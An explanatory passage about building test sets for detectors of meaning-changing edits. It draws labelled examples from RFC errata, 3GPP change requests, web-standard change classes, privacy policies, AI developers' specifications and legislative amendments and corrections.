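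The next step is to remove duplicate edits. If an organisation renames a department in forty policies, the collection gains forty copies of one easy edit, and a detector's score will depend heavily on how it handles that edit. Keeping one copy and recording the count avoids this, and the count later helps to estimate how common each kind of edit is.

The final split has to keep all versions of a document together. Developers choose cut-offs and prompts on the development set, and the test set should measure how well those choices work on unfamiliar documents. If versions 1 and 2 of a policy were in one set and versions 2 and 3 in the other, the sets would share most of their text. Jiang and colleagues divided their 751 papers into 526 for training, 75 for development and 150 for testing, and kept all versions of each paper in the same set. Policies written from a common template should stay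 together too.

### The unit and its context

The unit determines how much text each label covers. A sentence isolates a change well, but a legal sentence may run through a list of ten sub-paragraphs, and a short one may begin "This does not apply to", which can't be understood without the sentence before it. A numbered provision usually states a complete rule and is often the best unit for laws, standards and policies. Its number helps with alignment but isn't enough on its own, because inserting a new section 4 renumbers everything after it.

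For software, the function is a natural unit because it has a name and clear boundaries, although one commit may change several functions for unrelated reasons. Using the whole document as the unit requires no alignment, but a single label then has to cover every edit in it.

To label an edited provision, an annotator needs both versions of it, the definitions it relies on, the provisions it cites and the other edits in the same revision. The detector should get the same information. If an annotator labels an edit to section 14 as meaning-changing because of a definition in section 2, and the detector sees only section 14, a miss may not reflect the detector's ability. Giving the detector both whole documents solves this problem and may be closer to real use, but the detector then also has to align the documents, which lowers scores.

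### Effects at a distance

An edit can change the meaning of a passage whose words stay the same. Suppose a contract defines a working day as Monday to Friday, and section 14 requires the supplier to answer complaints within three working days. If an editor adds Saturday to the definition, a complaint that arrives on a Thursday must be answered by Monday instead of Tuesday, although the text of section 14 has not changed.

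A comparison program reports only the edited definition. The builder should label the edit as material and record that it affects section 14. This record is particularly important if the test set uses unchanged passages as examples of "same meaning", because section 14 would otherwise be mislabeled. Searching for the defined term and following cross-references will find many of the affected passages.

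Other dependencies are harder to find. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether language models carry a changed fact through the rest of a document. In one example, a paper's dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80. Sentences that give the number need updating, and so do those that describe the dataset as "medium-scale", "neither tiny nor sprawling" or "a few hundred items".

The 122 test items use synthetic papers, written by a program from a list of facts and then paraphrased by a language model. Because the program records which sentences depend on which facts, Kruthof knows every sentence that should change. Of these 1,907 sentences, 442 contain neither the number nor its standard label, so a text search would miss them. That share depends on how he designed the generator and isn't an estimate for real documents.

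On these harder cases and a few that called for a deletion, the five systems he compared made the correct revision between 14.8% and 70.5% of the time. Most of the best system's successes rest on another language model's judgment, though that model agreed well with an outside human rater on a small sample. In most of the outright failures, the system had left the sentence unchanged. A builder who asks a model to list every passage affected by an edit should probably expect omissions too.

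Kruthof also checked whether real papers contain such dependencies. He took 199 papers from April 2026 that present datasets or benchmarks for language processing, and had a language model look for paragraphs in which a number supports a qualitative claim. It found at least one in 74 papers, or 37.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30.8% to 44.1%. The count relies on the model's judgment, covers one kind of paper, and doesn't measure how often authors change the number but forget to update the claim.

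The stale claim differs from section 14 in that "medium-scale" keeps its meaning but no longer fits the facts, so the new version contradicts itself. If the author updates the number and the adjective in the same revision, the two changes belong to one edit. If the author forgets to update the adjective, a detector that compares whole documents may flag that sentence with good reason, and the scorer shouldn't count that as a false alarm.

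### Signs of a faulty pipeline

A high ratio of additions and deletions to rewordings is the best-known warning sign of failed alignment, but it is weak evidence on its own. Even in arXivEdits, where people matched the sentences, 42,544 sentences are inserted or deleted, more than twice the number reworded, because scientists often rewrite whole passages. A better test is to search the new version for text similar to each deleted passage. If many deletions have a close counterpart, the alignment has failed or the text has moved.

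When edits begin at one point and continue to the end of the document, the numbering has usually shifted. In the forum post *Detailed legislation version tracking?*, someone who follows changes in the law complains that articles move or split, and that page and title numbers fill the comparison with irrelevant differences. Structural changes cause similar trouble. A paragraph may become a list item, as *Neural Graph Matching for Modification Similarity Applied to Electronic Document Comparison* (2022) points out, and a program that matches paragraphs only with paragraphs will miss the match.

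Two automatic checks are easy to run. First, if a version exists as both a PDF and a web page, comparing the two should produce no edits, so any that appear are extraction noise. Second, applying all the extracted edits to the old version should reproduce the new one exactly. This catches lost text but not bad alignment, since deleting the whole old version and inserting the whole new one would also pass.

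People still have to look at a sample. Jiang and colleagues had one annotator align ten papers by hand and compared the result with the matches that crowd workers had chosen by majority vote, getting an F1 of 94.2. A builder can do the same with a handful of documents, provided that the reader marks the edits before seeing the program's output. Checking only the extracted edits would reveal false ones but not the ones the program missed.

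If *n* random checks find no false edits, a statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate of false edits probably below 3 ÷ *n*, or 3% after 100 checks. The checks should cover many documents, because one badly extracted heading can spoil dozens of edits.

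## Change labels in technical standards and company policies

Standards bodies often classify their own changes, because a company that builds products from a standard needs to know whether a new version affects them. Companies seldom classify changes to their policies, so someone building a test set from policies has much weaker evidence of which edits change the meaning.

### Errata in internet standards

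Internet standards appear in a numbered series of documents called RFCs, most of which come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An RFC cannot be changed after publication, but a reader who finds a mistake can report an erratum on a web form with fields for the original and corrected text. Because the form pairs the old and new passages, someone building a test set can skip most of the extraction work.

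The form also asks the reporter to choose a type. In *Errata in RFCs*, the RFC Editor, which publishes the series, defines a Technical erratum as an error in the technical content and an Editorial erratum as an error of spelling, grammar, punctuation, syntax or formatting that does not affect the technical content. A first guess is to label Technical errata as material and Editorial errata as cosmetic.

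The RFC Editor's reporting guide, *How to Report Errata*, adds that a change to a keyword such as MUST or SHOULD counts as Technical, and that reporters who are unsure should choose Technical. If they do, doubtful edits are labeled Technical, which makes Editorial the cleaner label. Errors in examples are an exception. The Internet Engineering Steering Group's rules for IETF documents (IESG, 2021) generally treat them as Editorial, although such an error could matter to a programmer who copies the example into a product.

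Each report also has one of four statuses. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2023), in *Errare humanum est*, analysed all 6,759 reports filed from 2001 to 2022 and counted how many had each status:

| Status | Reports that should get it under the 2021 rules | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Typing and grammar errors; technical errors with a clear fix that matches the original intent | 42.5% |
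| Held for Document Update | Matters of style; clear technical errors whose fix needs discussion | 30.3% |
| Rejected | Mistaken reports; changes to what the community had agreed | 13.0% |
| Reported | Reports still waiting for a decision | 14.2% |

Keeping only the Verified errata would lose many cosmetic edits. *Current Process for Handling RFC Errata Reports* (Russo and Mahoney, 2026) explains that under the 2008 rules, reviewers were to hold trivial grammar corrections and harmless typos for a later update, and that the IESG did not move these to Verified until 2021. Consistent with this change, reviewers held only 7% of the 179 genuine reports they processed in 2022, according to a message in the mailing-list thread *Datatracker login for errata*.

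The rules also keep changes to how a protocol is meant to work out of the Verified group. Those changes are supposed to go in a new RFC, so a Verified technical erratum should only correct the text to match what the RFC's writers meant. Such a correction can still be material. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) cites a mistake in RFC 1534, which concerns DHCP, the protocol that gives devices their network addresses. The RFC gives the number of the "message type" option as 51, and erratum 545 corrects it to 53. The writers presumably meant 53, but the edit is material because programmers who relied on different versions would put different numbers into their messages.

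### Two disputed errata

Anyone can report an erratum and choose its type, and a reviewer can later correct the type. Staff of the RFC Production Center, which edits the series, can approve Editorial reports themselves, while a Technical report on an IETF document goes to the document's authors and the IETF's area directors. A reporter who wants a quick decision therefore has some reason to choose Editorial. The staff have an incentive to mark doubtful reports as Technical, because that passes the decision to someone with more authority.

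RFC 8713 shows how much two informed people can disagree, though the first incentive may not have played any part in the case. The RFC describes how a committee selects the IETF's leaders. One paragraph required nominees to give written consent that included a commitment to provide the resources for the job and an assurance that they would act in the community's interest. In December 2022 Rich Salz filed an erratum, labeled Editorial, to delete the paragraph, arguing that recent committees had collected this information through interviews and questionnaires.

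The area director, Lars Eggert, asked for advice the following August in a thread called *Help with three errata against RFC8713* (2023). Salz asked about four further reports of his, including this one, and called them "strictly editorial clarifications". Brian Carpenter agreed that the other three were editorial but said this one was not, because the requirements were important and should stay. Eggert held all the reports for a future update. That decision did not settle this report's type, which is still listed as Editorial in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2022).

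Carpenter was right under the rule that a material edit changes what a reader must do in some situation. A nominee who consents in writing but promises no resources fails the old requirement, which no longer applies once the paragraph is deleted. Salz's point about questionnaires concerns what committees do in practice, not what the text requires. A test-set builder who trusted the type would label the deletion cosmetic and then count a false alarm against every detector that flagged it.

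The reporter of an erratum to RFC 9110, on the protocol that carries web pages, filed it as Editorial, but the RFC Editor changed the type to Technical. Fielding (2022), one of the RFC's authors, asked for the change to be reversed because the erratum concerned the notes on changes from earlier versions, which have no technical effect. The RFC Editor answered that the erratum proposed new text and so needed the IESG's review, and that the area director could still make it Editorial. Reschke (2022) pointed out that every erratum changes, removes or adds text. An erratum may therefore be labelled Technical merely because the staff did not feel entitled to decide.

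### How far to trust the types

The record is large enough to be useful. McQuistin and colleagues count 3,471 Technical and 3,288 Editorial reports across 2,240 RFCs, and the RFC Editor offers the whole database as a file. The 2026 study of persistent errors found 2,321 Verified errata with a passage distinctive enough to search for, 1,247 of them Technical.

Nobody seems to have published how often reviewers change a type. The RFC Editor's *Report on RFC Errata* (2008) advises taking the labels "with a grain of salt" because many, especially the older ones, may be wrong, but it gives no figure.

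A builder could probably measure the rate from public records. When someone files an erratum, the system sends out an email with the type in its subject line, and many of these messages are in public archives. One from 2018, for instance, has the subject *[Editorial Errata Reported] RFC8311 (5399)* (2018), and a reply suggests changing the type to Technical. Comparing the subject lines with the types now in the database would show how many have changed. The result would not be an error rate, because a wrong type that nobody questioned would count as correct. (Estimating the errors themselves takes a second, independent label.)

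Alfred Hoenes filed 1,124 of the reports, about a sixth of the total, so his habits in choosing a type have a large effect on the collection. Most errata in introductions and reference lists are Editorial, while appendices and security sections have a larger share of Technical ones. A detector given the section title could therefore do better than chance without using the edit itself. Choosing some edits of each type from the same kinds of section would reduce that advantage.

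### Change requests for mobile networks

The specifications for mobile phone networks come from the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a collaboration between regional standards bodies. Once 3GPP has approved a specification, a technical change has to go through a change request, a form with the proposed edits marked in the text. ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), the European edition of 3GPP's procedures, gives the categories, and 3GPP's *Change Request forms* has the same list in a newer version:

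| Category | Official meaning | Provisional label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Corresponds to a change to an earlier release | That of the earlier change | Has an equivalent effect, perhaps in other words |
| B | Adds or deletes a feature | Material | Products can do more or less than before |
| C | Modifies how a feature functions | Material | Products have to behave differently |
| D | Editorial modification | Cosmetic | The rules forbid any impact on an implementation |
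| F | Correction | Undecided | May or may not change behaviour |

3GPP does not use the letter E for any category. Any individual member, such as a phone maker or network operator, can submit a request, which must name a category. If nobody can identify the category when the request comes up for approval, the request is automatically rejected, so almost every approved request should have a letter. But proposers cannot choose "unclear", so they have to pick a category even for a borderline edit.

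Category F needs the most careful checking. It covers errors that make a system operate incorrectly, ambiguities that could lead to incompatible products, mistakes made while inserting an earlier change, and mismatches between documents that describe a feature at different levels of detail. In an invented example, a specification says that a phone "shall try again after a short delay", and a category F request changes this to "shall try again after 10 seconds" because manufacturers have chosen different delays. A phone that tries again after two seconds arguably complies with the old text but violates the new one. The edit is therefore material, even though it adds no function.

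Another request, also in category F, might correct a mistaken reference from "clause 5.2" to "clause 5.3" in a sentence that also gives the clause's title. If no competent reader could have followed the wrong reference, the edit is cosmetic.

Proposers also have a reason to prefer F. When 3GPP considers a release stable, it "freezes" the release. The rules then forbid editorial requests, as well as requests to add or modify features, with exceptions for the latter such as aligning documents with one another. A company that wants to change a frozen specification thus has to present the change as an essential correction. The working group discusses each request first and can object, but some edits labelled F probably add new behaviour or only improve the wording, though nobody appears to have measured how many.

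The proposer's explanations on the form are better evidence than the letter. The proposer has to give the reason for the change and the consequences of not approving it. An entry such as "phones may lose the connection" suggests a material edit, and "the reader may be confused by the numbering" suggests a cosmetic one. Proposers write these entries to win approval, though, so they probably exaggerate the consequences.

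Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*, downloaded 205,374 approved change requests and extracted the fields from 189,904 of them with a program. A language model read the stated reasons and consequences and marked 4,869 requests as security-related. For a benchmark, the team kept the 529 that an earlier study had also listed as security-related, then narrowed them to 200 by checking them by hand.

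One of the benchmark's tasks is to infer the reason for a change from the marked-up text, which is close to what an annotator does with an edit. Dong and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses in specifications, and so did Chen, Tang and colleagues, who used change requests to study security hazards in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*. Neither group set out to check the category letters. But Dong and colleagues say that editorial requests, as well as corrections, can reveal weaknesses in a specification. If they are right, some category D edits settle real ambiguities and belong with the material ones, but Dong and colleagues don't say how many.

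There are far more change requests than RFC errata. An independent guide, *The Change Request, field by field*, counted 516,786 change-request documents in August 2026, presumably including rejected proposals and successive drafts of the same proposal. Many are near copies, because a correction that affects three releases needs three requests. A builder should treat a category A request and its original as duplicates, or at least keep both in the development data or both in the test data.

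Version numbers provide a second label that doesn't depend on the proposer. In a number such as 17.4.2, the middle part goes up after a change of substance and the last part goes up after editorial changes only, so every edit between 17.4.2 and 17.4.3 should be cosmetic. Editorial-only versions are probably rare, since 3GPP prefers to save editorial fixes for the next technical revision. A step from 17.4 to 17.5 can therefore contain both kinds of edit, and only the individual change requests can separate them.

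### Web standards and JavaScript

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for web pages, defines types of change more carefully. Its Process Document classifies changes to a finished standard by how they affect conformance, meaning whether a product or page meets the standard. The committee in charge of ECMAScript, the standard behind the JavaScript programming language, uses a simpler method. It keeps the text in a public repository and begins the message for each commit, or saved change, with a prefix.

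| Label | What it covers | Provisional label |
|---|---|---|
| W3C class 1 | Broken links, faulty markup and other changes that leave the text alone | Cosmetic |
| W3C class 2 | Changes to the text that don't affect how one should interpret the requirements | Cosmetic |
| W3C class 3 | Changes that can affect conformance but add no feature | Material |
| W3C class 4 | New features | Material |
| W3C class 5 | Changes to the entries of an official registry | Usually material |
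| ECMAScript "Editorial" | Changes to the text that leave the required behaviour alone | Cosmetic |
| ECMAScript "Normative" | Changes to the behaviour that the standard requires | Material |

The W3C has a helpful rule for ambiguous text. If a product's conformance was unclear under the old text and becomes clear under the new one, the change is in class 3. For example, an editor might change a rule that every image on a page must have "a short description" so that it requires "a description of at most 100 characters". The author of a page with a 150-character description could have argued that it met the old rule, but it clearly fails the new one. This edit is more than a clarification under both the W3C's policy and the rule about situations. In 3GPP it might go under category F.

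Working groups usually propose the class themselves, and they have a reason to choose a low one. They can republish a standard with class 1 and 2 changes fairly easily, whereas higher classes require wider review. There seems to be no central database of classified W3C changes comparable to the errata file, so anyone building a test set would have to collect them from the change lists and repositories of individual standards.

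The ECMAScript prefixes are easier to collect because a simple search of the commit history finds them. The collection is much smaller than 3GPP's and comes from a single document, so all of it has to stay on one side of the split. A few other prefixes mark changes to the markup or to the repository's own files, and a builder can drop most of those. The people who assign and check the prefixes know the text very well. They too can save time by calling a change Editorial, because a Normative change needs the committee's agreement.

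Most errors in these labels are probably honest mistakes. The standard describes JavaScript's behaviour as numbered steps, which an editor may want to tidy. Renaming a variable throughout is cosmetic, but reordering steps may not be. Suppose the old text converts the first of two inputs to a number and then the second, and a commit with the prefix "Editorial" swaps these steps. Nearly every program gives the same result. But if neither input can be converted, the program stops at whichever conversion comes first, so a programmer may see a different error message. That makes the edit material despite its prefix, and a detector might well find the difference when the editor did not.

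### Privacy policies and terms of service

Many users of a detector will want to compare documents that are more like company policies than network protocols, and old versions of company policies are plentiful. For *Privacy Policies over Time* (2021), Ryan Amos and colleagues collected about a million privacy policies from the Internet Archive, which has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. They sampled each site about every six months, so the difference between two consecutive copies may combine several edits.

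Open Terms Archive, a public project that tracks the terms of online services, checks pages much more often and stores each new version in a repository. Its software writes the messages for these versions automatically, so they don't describe what the company changed. The messages can still help with cleaning, because the software separately marks versions that changed when volunteers altered the rules for extracting text from a page. In those versions, the stored text may differ even though the company has edited nothing.

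Neither archive has labels showing which edits change the meaning. The closest thing to a label is the notice a company sends its users, since many companies promise in their policies to send one before any "material change". But "material" has a narrower sense there than in a test set. In American consumer law, roughly, something is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's decisions. A company could shorten the period for keeping its server logs from 90 days to 60 and reasonably decide that no customer would care. The edit still changes what the policy requires, so a detector should count it as meaning-changing.

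A notice is weak evidence that a version contains at least one material edit. It covers the whole version, and the company may write only that it has "updated" its policy. Companies also send notices about harmless rewrites, perhaps out of legal caution or to get credit for plainer language.

The absence of a notice is even weaker evidence. The company may have thought the change unimportant, announced it in an app that no archive records, or failed to announce it. It also has an incentive to keep quiet about changes that customers would dislike. If a builder labelled every unannounced edit as cosmetic, they would mislabel policy reversals made without notice, which users of the detector would most want to catch.

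Suppose a fitness app changes its policy from "We delete your location history after 30 days" to "We keep your location history for as long as you have an account", and the company's email to users describes the revision as "clearer and easier to read". The company now keeps a runner's routes from last spring, which the old policy required it to delete. The edit is material, even though the email suggests it is cosmetic.

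For policies, then, notices are mainly useful for finding versions worth reading. People still have to label the edits one by one.

### AI developers' specifications and safety policies

The closest texts to a governing specification are those AI developers publish about their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, describes how the company's models should behave. Anthropic's constitution does the same for its Claude models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out the safety measures the company intends to take as its models become more capable.

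OpenAI publishes the Model Spec in dated versions. Anthropic numbers the versions of its scaling policy and summarises the main changes in each. These summaries are more informative than a typical privacy policy notice, but they cover only the changes the company considers important. A test set builder can use them to find material edits, though an edit they leave out could be material or cosmetic.

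In May 2025, for example, Anthropic revised its scaling policy to narrow the range of insiders against whom its third-level security standard had to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The edit is material because, if the company had no adequate defence against one of the newly excluded insiders, it would have fallen short of the standard before the revision but not after it. The company described the change openly, so the summary and the text agree.

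Some new versions are almost complete rewrites, so they give the test set few single edits to label. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, while the one it published in January 2026 is a long document that explains its reasons in prose. A text-alignment program would find few matching passages and report almost everything as deleted or inserted. People can still ask whether a given principle survived, but to answer they have to compare the two documents as a whole.

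The main limitation is the small number of versions. Even a developer that revised its specification every month would provide only twelve comparisons a year, all of the same document. If a builder collected 30 material edits from such a history and a detector caught them all, the detector's true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of checks. The rate could perhaps be higher, since edits to one document by one team tend to resemble each other. It makes more sense to develop a detector on errata and change requests, and to keep the few edits from AI developers' documents for a final test.

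## Amendment notes and editorial corrections in legislation

Unlike most companies, legislatures have to spell out their edits. To raise a $50 fee set in section 12 of a law, for example, parliament passes an amending act with an instruction such as "In section 12, omit '$50', substitute '$60'". An official publisher then produces a consolidated text, or compilation, of the whole law with the new fee in place. If a published EU law contains a mistake, the EU issues a corrigendum, a notice that gives the wrong words and the right ones. In Australia, the compilers can fix small errors themselves as editorial changes, which they record in notes at the end of the compilation.

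Some compilers' notes also record legal changes that don't alter the text. In the UK's official copy of the *Interpretation Act 1978*, a note under the heading for modifications "not altering text" records that a 2003 tax act excluded part of the first schedule. The schedule's wording is the same, but it no longer applies in full. Federal Register of Legislation (2015) describes similar endnotes in Australian compilations for transitional rules that affect how a provision operates. Provisions with such notes shouldn't serve as examples of "same meaning".

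Some edits made by amending acts only tidy up terminology, and some corrections change what people must do. Labelling every amendment as material and every correction as cosmetic would therefore mislabel some edits.

### RegTrack

*RegTrack* (Yu, Li and Ostarek, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to sort legal amendments by their effect. It labels changes to six EU laws on the environment, transport and emissions. The paper calls all six regulations, though two are directives. The researchers cut each consolidated version into its smallest numbered provisions, such as paragraphs and points. A program paired provisions with the same number in consecutive versions, then paired any remaining provisions whose text was at least 85% similar, and treated the rest as additions or deletions. This produced 4,772 entries, about three-quarters of them unchanged.

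Each entry has one of six classes: no change, syntactic change (a rewording), reference update, semantic change, addition or deletion. If several apply, the entry gets the one with the strongest legal effect. Under the guidelines, a change is semantic if a manufacturer would have to alter its behaviour or reporting. This resembles the rule about situations but is narrower as written, because many EU provisions impose duties on governments.

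Two entries from the EU's emissions trading law show the difference. In one, "SMEs covered by the Community scheme" becomes "small and medium-sized enterprises covered by the EU ETS". Yu and colleagues label this edit syntactic because the scheme was renamed but the same companies keep the same access. The other entry adds shipping companies to a provision that sets which businesses can use emission allowances from another country. Most of the sentence is unchanged, but they label the edit semantic because the provision now covers more businesses.

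The program also suggested a class for each entry before anyone labelled it:

1. If the texts were identical, it suggested no change.
2. If they cited different laws, it suggested a reference update.
3. If a number, date or key unit differed, it suggested a semantic change.
4. If none of these applied and the texts were more than 85% similar, it suggested a syntactic change.
5. It suggested a semantic change for everything else.

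Three annotators first labelled a sample and discussed their disagreements. Two of them then labelled each remaining entry, seeing the program's suggestion but not each other's answer, and the third settled any dispute. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators, was 0.9332.

The kappa of 0.9332 is very high, partly because most of the entries were easy. Identical provisions count as unchanged by definition, so nobody had to interpret them. Only 347 entries, about 7%, have labels that required judging the effect of new wording or a new citation. Given the published mix of classes, the kappa corresponds to disagreement on roughly 135 entries. If all of those were among the 347, the annotators disagreed on nearly four in ten of the hard cases. Some disagreements must have been about whether two provisions matched, so the true share is probably lower. A separate kappa for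 the reworded provisions would show how well the annotators agreed on the hard cases.

#### Anchoring and legal training

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have biased annotators towards the answer they saw first. The risk is greatest for the edits that matter most to a test set. Changing "shall" to "may" in a long paragraph alters no number and leaves the text well over 85% similar, so the program would suggest classifying it as a syntactic change. Two annotators who never see each other's answers can both accept that suggestion, and their shared mistake would raise kappa.

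The annotators overruled the program at least once. A provision on scrapped vehicles used to require treatment in line with an old waste directive. The new text cites a newer directive and adds the "waste hierarchy", an order of preference for dealing with waste. Under its rules, the program should have suggested a reference update, but the final label is semantic. A builder can measure anchoring by hiding the suggestions for a random sample of the changed provisions and comparing the labels with those made when the suggestions were visible.

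RegTrack's three annotators were all computer scientists working on legal texts. Legal expertise matters little for many edits, such as a target changing from 37.5% to 55%, but it matters more when an edit replaces a legal term or a citation. An annotator has to check the definitions, and perhaps the transitional rules, to be sure that "Community scheme" and "EU ETS" cover the same companies. A new citation may look like a routine update even though the newer law adds a duty. Annotators with the same training can also overlook the same things. RegTrack has only 81 rewordings and reference updates, so a lawyer could review all of them in a few days.

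#### Model results

Yu and colleagues used one of the six laws to tune cut-offs and tested models on the other five. The main score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes equally. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, had the best classification score, 0.916, when it was given provisions already paired with their counterparts. It scored 0.568 when it first had to find each provision's counterpart among all the provisions in the other version.

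The first score, published as 0.916, looks too high. Matched pairs can't be additions or deletions, so the task has only four classes, and the model's F1 scores on those average 0.874. The average reaches 0.916 only if you count additions and deletions as two more classes with perfect scores.

Almost half of the drop to 0.568 comes from syntactic changes, where the model's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0, but the five test laws seem to contain only seven of these changes. The fall from 0.97 to 0.39 on semantic changes is better evidence, because the test laws have about 75 of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 found the right counterpart for 72% of the semantic changes and recognised only 39% of deletions. If it paired a deleted provision with an unrelated one, the pair would look like a change of meaning.

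A real tool might do better, because the prompts apparently gave the model the text of each provision without its article number, and the researchers' own program had relied on those numbers. A much smaller encoder got the best score on the combined task, 0.600.

### Labels from commentaries and keywords

Lawyers and legal publishers annotate legal texts for their own work, and two earlier teams used those annotations as weak labels. In *Automatic Detection of Significant Updates in Regulatory Documents*, Asooja, Ó Foghlú and colleagues (2017) wanted to spare tax professionals from reading every new version of a document. Their employer, Propylon, sells software that shows the history of a legal text, including versions that changed only spelling or formatting.

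Asooja and colleagues had 41,965 versions of documents about US federal tax law from 2005 to 2015, with a commentary that summarised the changes. The commentary cites Public Laws, which are acts of Congress, and Treasury Decisions, which the Treasury uses to issue regulations. On the advice of subject experts, the researchers called a version significant if those citations had changed. By this rule, 24,839 versions (59%) were significant.

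All other updates count as insignificant. Suppose the tax authority adjusts a threshold for inflation and the publisher updates the document without citing a new Public Law or Treasury Decision. Some people now owe a different amount of tax, but the version gets the same label as a corrected typo. Asooja and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that closing it would have required expensive labelling by experts. A version could also be wrongly labelled significant if the publisher merely corrected a citation.

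They predicted the labels with a standard classifier trained on the words found in only one of two successive versions. Its F1 was 0.917 in cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn, and 0.901 on a separate 30% of the data. Using only the number of changed words gave an F1 of about 0.73, so the size of an edit is a useful clue by itself.

The particular words probably help because the labels depend on where a change came from. One act of Congress can amend dozens of tax provisions and add the same terms, dates and section numbers to many of them. A classifier trained on some of those edits can identify the others from these shared details, without using the meaning of the edits. Keeping all versions of a document on one side of the train-test split would make this harder, but Asooja and colleagues don't mention doing so. The method also ignores word order, so it would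 find no difference between "the seller must notify the buyer" and "the buyer must notify the seller".

Li, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Relevant Differences Between Similar Legal Texts*, used labels that say even less about an edit's effect. They worked with a database of 3,786 international investment treaties, in which experts had sorted articles by their role, such as definitions or exceptions. Keywords then assigned each article to topics such as labour or the environment. The researchers took pairs of very similar sentences from articles with the same role and compared their sets of topics, *A* and *B*:

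overlap = number of topics in both *A* and *B* ÷ number of topics in *A* or *B*

Differences between pairs with identical sets counted as stylistic, and those between pairs whose sets overlapped by less than one third counted as relevant. Pairs in between, which are likely to be some of the hardest, were left out. Adding 2,442 clearly dissimilar pairs brought the total to 12,968, of which 8,430 were stylistic and 2,096 relevant.

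RoBERTa, a language model trained on these labels, reached an F1 of 0.939. The test labels came from the same keyword rule, so the score mainly shows how well the model reproduces that rule. In 60% of its errors, the model labeled a stylistic pair as relevant. In one such pair, a country shall "encourage" investments in the first treaty and "promote" them in the second.

The dataset has no revision histories, since most of the work is comparing sentences that happen to be alike. More importantly, a change from "shall" to "may" leaves a sentence's topics the same, so the rule would label it stylistic. These labels would train a detector to ignore many material edits, though they may suit a lawyer looking for clauses on different subjects.

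### When officials say that nothing has changed

Australia has one of the clearest official definitions of a cosmetic edit. The *Acts and Instruments (Framework Reform) Act 2015* gave the First Parliamentary Counsel, who heads the federal drafting office, the power to make editorial changes while preparing a compilation. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Editorial changes reports* page, the power covers errors in spelling, grammar, punctuation, numbering, cross-referencing and amendments. The office may not use it to change the law's effect, resolve an ambiguity or rewrite legislation.

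The office publishes reports that list every use of the power and the reason for it. Many entries are good examples of cosmetic edits for a test set. *Editorial Changes—Report No. 16* (2023) lists changes from the second half of 2023, when the compilers changed "not less that" to "not less than", corrected "mininium" and put definitions back into alphabetical order.

But the largest category in that report, with 51 of the 119 changes, is "Give effect to the misdescribed amendments as intended". An amendment is misdescribed when its instructions don't fit the text they are supposed to change. In one case from *Editorial Changes—Report No. 20* (2025), the instruction was to replace "$1.36 for DVEA" with "$1.39" in a set of rules on aged-care payments. The rules contained "$1.36" but not the full phrase, so the compilers replaced only the amount.

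The office can fairly say that it didn't change the law, because the amendment was meant to raise the amount. Its label describes the difference between the amendment as written and as applied. A test set compares the old compilation with the new one, and the change there from $1.36 to $1.39 is material. In another entry from 2023, the amending rules contained a new clause on film companies' agreements but lacked the instruction to insert it, so the compilers inserted it as an editorial change. Misdescribed amendments still make up 29 of the 56 changes in *Editorial Changes—Report No. 22* (2026), which covers the second half of that year.

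A few entries require a judgment about what the lawmakers wanted. *Editorial Changes—Report No. 1* (2016) describes an amendment to the family law rules that was meant to replace "15.23 and 19.18" with "15.23, 19.18 and 26B.18". The existing text said "19.19", and the compilers kept that number because they took "19.18" to be a mistake. They were probably right, but their text cites a different rule from the amendment. Small grammatical changes are also worth checking. One entry in the 2025 report replaces a full stop with "; and" between two parts of a definition. The change seems harmless there, but in a list of conditions, the choice between "and" and "or" determines whether someone must meet all of them.

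An editorial change can accompany a material one. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which maintains the United States Code, gives the example of an amendment that removes a provision's expiry date. Because the provision is now permanent, the editors may move it from a note into its own section.

#### Corrigenda in the EU

A corrigendum to an EU law may apply to one or several language versions (Biel and Pytel, 2020), and it is supposed to restore the text that the lawmakers adopted. People who relied on the faulty text may still have to change what they do, and Bobek (2009) subtitled his study of corrigenda "Community Law as Quicksand".

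A single notice can contain both kinds of edit. A 1970 notice in the Official Journal of the European Communities changes the date on which a regulation was made from 12 March to 28 May 1959. This edit is meaning-changing because it alters a stated fact. On a form attached to the regulation, the notice changes "Date and dispatch of return" to "Date of dispatch of return". Few readers could have misunderstood the first version, so that edit is cosmetic. The notice also replaces "Fissile material production" with "Nuclear production" on the form, and only someone who knows nuclear law could say whether an operator would have to report different figures.

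Biel and Pytel found that terminology and phraseology made up the largest group of corrections in their material. They also found that the correction process was inconsistent, so the absence of a corrigendum is poor evidence that a text is correct.

Other language versions can help to check a correction. If the French and German texts had the right date all along, the English date was probably a slip, though the English edit is still material. But comparing languages can also lead to wrong labels. In RegTrack, Yu and colleagues also derived labels for the German texts from the English ones. They labeled a German edit syntactic if the English provision hadn't changed, so a corrigendum that fixed a serious translation error only in German would be labeled syntactic too. They checked the derived labels by hand and didn't use them in their experiments, but a larger project might skip the check.

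#### Codification in Texas

Texas makes the same kind of claim about whole bodies of law as it reorganises its old statutes into codes, each on one subject. Drafters may rearrange, renumber and modernise the text but may not change its meaning, and the legislature declares that it intends no substantive change.

In *Fleming Foods of Texas v. Rylander* (1999), a company claimed a refund of sales tax it had paid to its suppliers, who had passed the money on to the state. The old statute had limited such claims to those who paid the state directly. The new Tax Code referred only to the person who paid the tax. The state argued that the old limit still applied because the codification was non-substantive. The Supreme Court of Texas applied the clear words of the code and held that the company could make its claim.

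Under the rule about situations, dropping the limit was a material edit because the company could claim under the new text but not under the old. The legislature's declaration still has some force when the new wording is ambiguous. A court can then use the old statute to interpret it, and the meaning may stay the same partly because the legislature declared it unchanged. But few provisions reach a court, so nobody can use judgments to estimate how often the non-substantive label is wrong.

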